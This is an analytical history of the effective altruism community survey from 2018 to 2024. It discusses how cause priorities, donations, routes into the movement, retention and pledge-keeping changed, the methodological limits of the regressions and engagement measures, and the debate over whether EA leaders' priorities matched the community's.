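"Core" can also be defined in other ways. In its post on routes into the movement, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* measured involvement by whether respondents had taken the Giving What We Can pledge and had also changed, or expected to change, career because of effective altruism. About 23% of respondents met this standard, but only 38% of those belonged to the Forum, so Forum members cannot represent committed effective altruists as a whole.

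### What the regressions can show

Forum members differ from other respondents in many ways besides membership, so the team ran regressions to separate these differences. *Analysis Details* lists the factors the team tried, including age, gender, diet, field of study, type of career, career coaching from 80,000 Hours and how people had become involved. Race, education, income and donations added little.

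One model predicted each person's single top priority, with poverty as the baseline, and excluded the 403 people who had chosen more than one. Including them barely changed the results. Other models used the whole five-point scale. LessWrong and Forum members were still more likely to favour AI risk after the adjustments, as were people who had become involved through 80,000 Hours or a personal contact. People who had come through Giving What We Can tended to favour poverty. Women remained more likely to choose poverty or climate change and less likely to choose AI risk.

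None of the models accounted for more than 17% of the variation in people's preferences, so they cannot predict an individual's priorities well, and they leave out most of what shapes those priorities. The average differences between members and non-members can still be real, even if opinions vary widely within both groups. But if an omitted factor, such as an interest in technology, leads people both to join LessWrong and to worry about AI, its effect will appear in the models as an effect of LessWrong membership. The models also assume that a predictor's effect is equally strong at each step of the scale. Some predictors violated this assumption, which is another reason the team advised caution.

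Rethink Priorities was tempted to infer that people move towards AI risk as they become more involved, but stressed that it reached this interpretation only after seeing the results. At least two other explanations could also account for committed members' greater interest in AI. People who already care about AI may find more to interest them on the Forum and LessWrong, and people who care mainly about poverty may leave when they find that the core of the movement has other priorities.

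After the team controlled for group membership, when people had first heard of EA made little difference to most cause preferences. This may not contradict the 2017 gap between veterans and newcomers, because newer members were much less likely to belong to LessWrong or the Forum. If people join the Forum over time and reading it changes their views, comparing only people with the same membership removes that effect.

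A commenter on the launch post had suggested asking people which cause they preferred when they first got involved. Memory is unreliable, but the answers would have helped distinguish people who changed their minds from those who were already worried about AI when they joined.

### Donations

The survey asked about donations in 2017, and 1,891 self-identified EAs (73%) answered. The published breakdown implies a total of about $18 million, up from $9.8 million for 2016. The median rose only slightly. Rethink Priorities later calculated it as $832, excluding people who joined in 2018.

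About a dozen people gave more than $100,000 each, and together they supplied 57% of the money. The 47.8% of donors who gave $1,000 or less supplied 1.5%. The total can therefore rise or fall depending on whether a few rich donors fill in the survey, so the near-doubling is poor evidence that effective altruists had become more generous.

Students made up 45% of the sample. Even among full-time workers who were not students, the median donation was 3.7% of income, and only about a fifth gave 10% or more. Only 24% of respondents said they gave as much as they wanted to, while 57% said financial constraints kept them from giving more.

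Giving was easier to predict than cause preference. The team compressed the donation scale so that huge gifts would not dominate the analysis. Individual income was the strongest predictor and alone explained about 37% of the variation in donations. Adding the Giving What We Can pledge, student status and years in the movement raised the share explained to about 45%. Students gave slightly less than non-students with similar incomes, and newcomers gave slightly less than longer-standing members.

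### Routes into the movement

When asked where they had first heard of effective altruism, 16% of respondents named a personal contact, the most common specific answer. LessWrong and 80,000 Hours also ranked high. Many people wrote in an answer under "Other", and about 30% of those answers named the philosopher Peter Singer.

How respondents first heard of EA varied a great deal by year. 80,000 Hours was the source for 9% of those who first heard of EA in 2016, 13% in 2017 and 25% in the first months of 2018. Giving What We Can was one of the main sources in the early years but never exceeded 5% after 2012, and LessWrong declined from about 2015. When asked what got them more deeply involved, about half of those who joined in 2017 or 2018 included 80,000 Hours. GiveWell was the second most common answer across the whole sample.

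Six people misremembered when they first came into contact with 80,000 Hours, giving 2009 or 2010, before it existed. Six errors among about 2,500 answers are too few to explain a rise from 9% to 25%, but this count leaves out wrong dates that were possible.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours asked which sources produced the most dedicated members. Rethink Priorities found that the number of Forum members from each source correlated strongly with the total number of people from that source (r = 0.93), and concluded that sources differed little in how involved their recruits were. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a source with ten times as many recruits as another will usually supply more Forum members even if its recruits are half as likely to join the Forum.

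Comparing percentages has its own problems. Recent recruits had had less time to become involved, which counted against 80,000 Hours. A source that drove away all but its keenest recruits would also look excellent, because only those recruits would remain to take the survey.

### How long people stay

The team used two methods to estimate how many people stay in the movement. One was to match email addresses across survey rounds. Of the self-identified EAs who gave an address in 2015, 15% gave the same one in 2018, almost as many as had done so in 2017. Of those who gave one in 2017, 27% gave it again in 2018.

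If everyone who did not reappear had left, the movement would have lost 73% of its members in a single year. At that rate, only about 2% of the 2015 group would have remained after three years, not 15%. Most of the missing people must have changed email address, left the field blank or skipped the survey, so the email figures greatly underestimate retention.

The other method compared how many people took an earlier survey with how many 2018 respondents said they had joined by then. It suggested that about 60% remained after four or five years, and Hurford guessed that the true rate was close to this. Giving What We Can's 2014 figures showed that it lost 5.8% of its members each year, which implied that 74% would remain after five years.

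The 60% figure depends on how well each survey reached its population. It equals the true retention rate multiplied by the share of remaining veterans who took the 2018 survey, divided by the share of effective altruists who took the earlier one. If the two shares were equal, the estimate is right. If the 2018 share was a quarter lower than the earlier one, true retention was 80%, and if it was a quarter higher, 48%. A reader argued that veterans tire of repeating the survey, which would make the estimate too low, but the 2018 survey also had unusually wide reach, which would make it too high.

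### Keeping the Giving What We Can pledge

In 2018, 843 respondents said they had taken the Giving What We Can pledge. In the *EA Survey 2018 Series*, Hurford and Dullaghan checked whether pledgers reported donating 10% of their income. They left out students, who pledge only 1% of their spending money, and people earning $10,000 or less. Of the rest, 62% reached 10% in 2015, 54% in 2016 and 52% in 2017.

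Some of those who fell short of 10% may still have kept the pledge. People can save up two years of donations and give them together, and averaging 2015 and 2016 raised the share who reached 10% to 69%. One commenter said that British and Australian tax years don't match the calendar year, so a member who gives exactly 10% each tax year will often give less than 10% in one calendar year and more in the next. Another noted that Giving What We Can lets members who get no tax deduction base the pledge on income after tax. Hurford replied that about 22% of the pledgers who had joined before 2017 gave no more than 5% of their income in 2017, and that tax rules could not fully explain giving so little.

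Hurford also checked whether people wrongly believed they had pledged. Among 190 who had given their names and joined before 2017, 59 had fallen short, but 48 of those appeared on Giving What We Can's membership list, so such mistakes could explain only a small part of the shortfall. The median non-student pledger still gave 10% of income, compared with 2.2% for non-students who had not pledged.

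The dropouts are a bigger problem. Jeff Kaufman commented that people who took the pledge and later drifted away from effective altruism would mostly not have taken the survey, so he expected the true rate of pledge-keeping to be much lower. Giving What We Can had just over 3,000 members in 2018, so the survey reached about 28% of them. If 60% of the members surveyed kept the pledge but only 30% of the rest did, the overall rate would be about 38%. Each ten-point drop in the rate among the rest lowers the overall rate by about seven points. The bias could be smaller than Kaufman expected, because some members never took much interest in effective altruism and may have kept giving without seeing the survey.

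Dropout could also explain why people who had pledged earlier seemed more likely to give 10%. If those who break the pledge stop taking the survey, the early pledgers who remain will appear more likely to keep it, even if nobody has become more generous. The trend was not statistically significant under a stricter test that allowed for the dozen or so comparisons in the analysis.

Kaufman proposed choosing 25 Giving What We Can members at random and trying to reach each one by handwritten letter, phone call or a message through a friend. Giving What We Can had a membership list to sample from, and the EA Survey had no equivalent. If nearly all 25 replied, the margin of error would still be close to 20 percentage points, but the answers would include people who had drifted away.

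## The 2019 survey and the move to Rethink Priorities

In 2019 the team added three questions that made it easier to study how core and casual members differed. It required respondents to choose among five broad causes, and asked whether they had changed cause since joining and how engaged they were.

### A sample with fewer newcomers

The survey was live by September, when Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 09/2019* (2019) advertised it with a $1,000 prize. It drew 2,987 people, about 16% fewer than in 2018, but the number of self-identified EAs fell by only 4%, to 2,513.

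The demographics post in Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* described much the same group as before. The median age was 28. Of those who answered each question, 71% were men, 87% were white and 72% were on the political left or centre-left. A fifth of those who named their undergraduate university had attended one of the world's top 20.

Some apparent changes came from the way the team calculated percentages. The share on the left had been just over 60% in 2018, but that figure counted people who skipped the question. Without them, it was 71%. Rethink Charity also reversed the white share for two years, giving it as 89% in 2018 and 78% in 2017. Allowing for people who declined to answer, the white share had barely changed in three rounds.

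The median time respondents had spent in the movement rose from one year in 2018 to three in 2019, and the mean rose from 2 years to 3.8. If the same people had answered both surveys, each figure would have risen by only one year. Any new recruits would have made the increase smaller.

Dropout among recent joiners could have raised the averages, but only if a great many had left. If the newer half of the 2018 sample had averaged half a year in the movement and the older half three and a half years, about 70% of the newer half would have had to leave for the mean to reach 3.8 years in 2019. That assumes nobody in the older half left and nobody new joined. More likely, the 2019 survey reached fewer newcomers, or the 2018 survey had reached unusually many. Rethink Charity also warned that researchers had differed over the years in whom they included.

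### Giving and routes into the movement

Most respondents donated, but far fewer planned to earn to give. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 81% of those who answered a question about their activities (1,623 people) reported a donation influenced by EA principles. In the careers post, Rethink Charity found that 38% of those who named a career plan intended to earn to give, and 37% hoped to work at an EA organisation. Members of Giving What We Can were no more likely than non-members to choose earning to give.

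How people had joined helped predict which causes they favoured. In regressions from the causes post of Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, people who had become involved through The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes giving to fight extreme poverty, were 16 percentage points more likely than others to choose poverty as their broad cause. The difference was 10 points for Giving What We Can. People who had come through 80,000 Hours tended to rate AI risk more highly.

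Rethink Priorities reported that 50.7% of respondents to the 2020 survey named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved in EA. Among people who joined in 2020, 17.1% had first heard of EA from a personal contact, 16.5% from 80,000 Hours and 15.2% from podcasts.

### Why two causes came first

The 2019 questionnaire included two questions about causes, and a different cause came first in each. In the first, respondents rated specific causes on the usual five-point scale. Global poverty again received the most top priority ratings. Climate change came second and AI risk third, reversing their 2018 order, though the gap between them was small. Longer-standing members usually care less about climate change than newcomers do, so their larger share of the sample doesn't explain its rise.

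The second was the forced-choice question, which offered Global Poverty, Animal Welfare, Meta, "Long Term Future / Catastrophic and Existential Risk Reduction" and Other. Of the 2,024 people who answered, 40.8% chose the Long Term Future, the most popular option.

Vote-splitting among the long-term causes explains part of the difference. But when Rethink Charity combined the four existential-risk options on the detailed list, as in 2018, poverty still led. The Long Term Future also needed votes from people whose favourite cause had no broad option of its own. The table shows which broad option the supporters of each specific cause most often chose. People who gave several causes the top rating appear in more than one row.

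| Top priority on the detailed list | Most common broad choice | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | Global Poverty | 87% |
| AI risk | Long Term Future | 85% |
| Animal welfare | Animal Welfare | 80% |
| Other existential risks | Long Term Future | 77% |
| Nuclear security | Long Term Future | 60% |
| Meta | Meta | 60% |
| Biosecurity | Long Term Future | 55% |
| Climate change | Long Term Future | 46% |
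| Mental health | Global Poverty | 37% |
| Cause prioritisation | Meta | 36% |
| Rationality, decision making and science | Long Term Future | 33% |

Climate change was the second most popular specific cause, so it made a large difference that nearly half its supporters chose the Long Term Future when they had to pick a broad cause. Of those who put cause prioritisation first, 35% also chose it. The forced choice also drew answers from at least 337 people who had not given any cause the top rating on the detailed list, since only 1,687 respondents had done so.

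The 41% is a poor measure of support for longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future should weigh heavily in decisions about doing good. The option's label also mentioned catastrophic risks, and a person can fear a pandemic or a climate disaster for the sake of people alive today. The question measured support for a broad group of causes, while the detailed list showed which single cause had the most supporters.

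As in 2018, support was broader on the full scale. Sixty-two percent of respondents rated poverty a top or near-top priority, and most other causes got between 34% and 49%. For each cause on the list, at least 59% wanted it to receive significant resources.

LessWrong members were about 20 points more likely than non-members to choose the Long Term Future after the team adjusted for other factors, and people who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely. But the model explained only about 15% of the variation. A reader also objected to Rethink Charity's statement that anyone who treated such associations as real would be wrong no more than 5% of the time. The 5% is the chance that a test will find a relationship where none exists. If 10 of 100 factors matter and the tests detect all 10, four or five of the other 90 will also appear to matter, and nearly a third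 of the findings will be false.

### Changing cause

Of the 1,944 people who answered the question about changing causes, 42% said they had prioritised a different cause when they first became involved. Among the 784 who named their earlier cause, 57% named poverty and 11% named climate change.

If most people start with poverty, most of those who change cause will have left poverty, even if every cause loses the same share of its supporters. The 57% figure therefore doesn't show that poverty lost supporters unusually fast. The forced-choice answers are better evidence. Of the people who chose Global Poverty, 84% had never changed cause, while 55% of those who chose the Long Term Future had changed. Among people still in the movement, many more had switched to the Long Term Future than to poverty.

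Rethink Charity inferred which cause the switchers now preferred from the forced-choice question, rather than asking them directly. On that question, 53% of them picked the Long Term Future (the post's summary gives 54%), but someone who had moved from poverty to climate change could easily have given that answer. People who had moved away from poverty were more spread out on the detailed list. AI risk was their most common choice, but most picked other causes.

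These results depend on respondents' memories. The switchers had been in the movement for an average of 3.6 years, and people who now care about AI may misjudge how much they cared about it when they joined. The respondents matched between the 2015 and 2017 surveys were far fewer, but they had recorded their views at the time. Both methods miss anyone who joined out of concern about poverty and then left.

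### Engagement and the leaders' priorities

The engagement question offered five levels. Level 1 meant having heard of EA but not engaging with it. Level 2 meant having read or listened to a few things, and level 3 meant doing so more often and sometimes considering EA principles when choosing a career or donating. Level 4 meant often considering those principles, and its examples were attending an EA Global conference, applying for career coaching and organising a meetup. Level 5 was for the heavily involved, "perhaps helping to lead an EA group or working at an EA-aligned organization".

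These examples tied the scale to opportunities that not everyone had. Rethink Priorities noted that people near London or San Francisco could get to EA Global more easily, and warned that the scale might not capture dedication. Of the respondents at level 5, 74% had attended EA Global, compared with almost none at levels 2 and 3. In the careers data, 607 people had never worked at an EA organisation but had applied to work at one or planned to, so the top level partly measured who had been hired.

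The scale soon became evidence in an argument about who represented the movement. Organisers of the invitation-only EA Leaders Forum had surveyed its attendees about which causes the community should favour. Critics, often citing the EA Survey, complained that the attendees' strong interest in the long-term future did not match the wider community's priorities. They made the same complaint about 80,000 Hours.

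In *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* (May 2020), Todd replied that anyone could take the EA Survey, so it was unclear why its overall averages should set priorities. The roughly 30 leaders wanted, on average, 54% of resources to go to long-term causes, 20% to meta and 24% to near-term causes. Among the roughly 450 survey respondents at level 5, 48% chose a long-term cause as their top priority, 28% chose meta and 24% chose a near-term cause. At levels 4 and 5 together, 43% favoured long-term causes and 33% near-term ones. Todd argued that the real divide appeared at lower levels, because the most popular causes at level 3 were poverty (29.8%) and climate change (19.5%).

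Todd saw that this argument might be circular. If people who care little about the long-term future find it hard to get jobs at EA organisations or places at EA Global, people at the top of the scale will favour long-term causes because of how the scale is defined. Todd therefore looked separately at EA Forum members, staff of EA organisations and long-standing members, and found a similar preference for long-term causes in each group. David Moss thought Forum membership was the better measure, because Forum members discussed a range of causes and did not need EA jobs to join.

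A bigger weakness of the comparison, which Todd partly acknowledged, is that the leaders had divided up resources while the survey respondents had named a top cause. If everyone at level 5 had wanted exactly the leaders' division, with 54% for long-term causes, they should all have named a long-term cause as the top priority, and the survey figure would have been close to 100%. Similar percentages can therefore reflect quite different opinions.

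Denise Melchin objected that people who did not share the focus on the long-term future might have stopped calling themselves engaged, or stopped identifying with EA at all, without changing what they gave or did. Michael Plant agreed, and argued that it would be no achievement if the leaders came to match the community because those who disagreed had left. He added that if representativeness mattered, the organisers could invite a wider range of people. Todd replied that such departures were a different problem from leaders failing to represent the current core, and that they deserved more attention.

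Jonas Vollmer knew more people who had converted to longtermism than who had left because of it, but was unsure whether this held for the whole community. Melchin wondered how many of the converts would accept the description. Melchin might have looked like a convert to others, but had remained agnostic and put the community's preferences first. Michelle Hutchinson had cared about the long-run future since about 2009 without knowing how to act on it, and so could also have been mistaken for a recent convert. The 42% who reported changing cause are ambiguous in the same way, since people can change what they work on without changing what they believe.

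Todd had a good case that the leaders were not isolated from the most active members, at least in which causes they ranked first. The survey could not resolve Melchin and Plant's concern, because the people they were worried about were the least likely to take it. The dispute also did not settle what effective altruists as a whole wanted. Rethink Priorities later estimated that the community had about 6,500 active members (plausibly 4,700 to 10,000), and that the survey had reached around 40% of the highly engaged and a smaller share of everyone else. If those estimates are right, the 2019 results overstate support for long-term causes in the community as a whole.

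### From Rethink Charity to Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities was a project of Rethink Charity throughout 2018 and 2019. Late in 2019, Marcus Davis and Hurford announced that it would become an independent charity, which they expected to take another six to twelve months. Sharing staff and a legal entity had made sense when Rethink Priorities had two or three people, but by then it had ten and made up a growing share of Rethink Charity's budget. Separating would also make it easier to accept donations. Rethink Priorities became its own legal entity as of July 2020, according to Rethink Priorities (2020).

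Neither organisation announced a date for handing over the survey. Rethink Priorities already listed running the EA Survey among its projects in December 2019. But in May 2020 Rethink Charity (2020) told donors that the two organisations would keep collaborating on it, and a post from June still credited the survey as "a project of Rethink Charity" with analysis by researchers at Rethink Priorities. Hurford launched the next round on 11 November 2020, and Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* credits the survey as a project of Rethink Priorities. Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing Giving Season 2020* (2020) also omits the survey from its list of projects. Ownership therefore probably changed between June and November 2020. Moss and Hurford worked on the survey before and after the change.

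### What changed after 2019

Under Rethink Priorities, the team shared responses, including names and email addresses, with the Centre for Effective Altruism unless people opted out. It also began asking about politics, religion and diet only every other year, to keep the questionnaire short. A commenter on *Please take the 2020 EA Survey* objected that organisers tend to work on the kinds of diversity they can measure, so groups missing from the data would get less attention. Moss answered that these figures had changed little from year to year, and that the team could do little with the politics question because only about 3% of respondents were right of centre.

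Rethink Priorities also tested its results more systematically. Besides comparing respondents from different referrers, it compared those who agreed to be contacted about future surveys with those who didn't. The second comparison treats those who declined as stand-ins for people who never took the survey. If their opinions differ from other respondents', giving them more weight shows how far the results might move. The test fails if people who skip the survey are unlike even its most reluctant respondents.

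In 2020 poverty still had the highest average rating, followed by cause prioritisation and AI risk, nearly level. Poverty's average had fallen steadily since 2015, while the averages for AI risk and animal welfare had risen. Rethink Priorities cautioned that these trends might reflect a change in who took the survey rather than in anyone's views. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, reported that poverty and AI risk had the highest ratings in 2022, with biosecurity close behind.

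The latest published results come from the 2024 survey, in which about 70% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about the same share rated poverty that highly. AI risk was the top priority for 35% and poverty for 30%. Both had gained support since 2019, when less than half of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority and 62% rated poverty that highly, but AI risk had gained more. Part of poverty's gain may be due to its relabeling as "global health and poverty". Support for the other causes remained broad. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Rethink Priorities' February 2026 digest of the results, reports that at least half of respondents wanted significant resources for each cause.

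The 2024 survey also asked respondents to divide up the movement's resources, much as the leaders had done in 2019. Those at engagement levels 4 and 5 gave long-term causes 38.9% on average, compared with 29.7% among less engaged members. The leaders had given them 54%, or about two-thirds excluding meta, which was not an option in the 2024 question. Opinions may have shifted in the five years between the surveys, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the close match Todd found in 2020 came partly from comparing answers to different questions.
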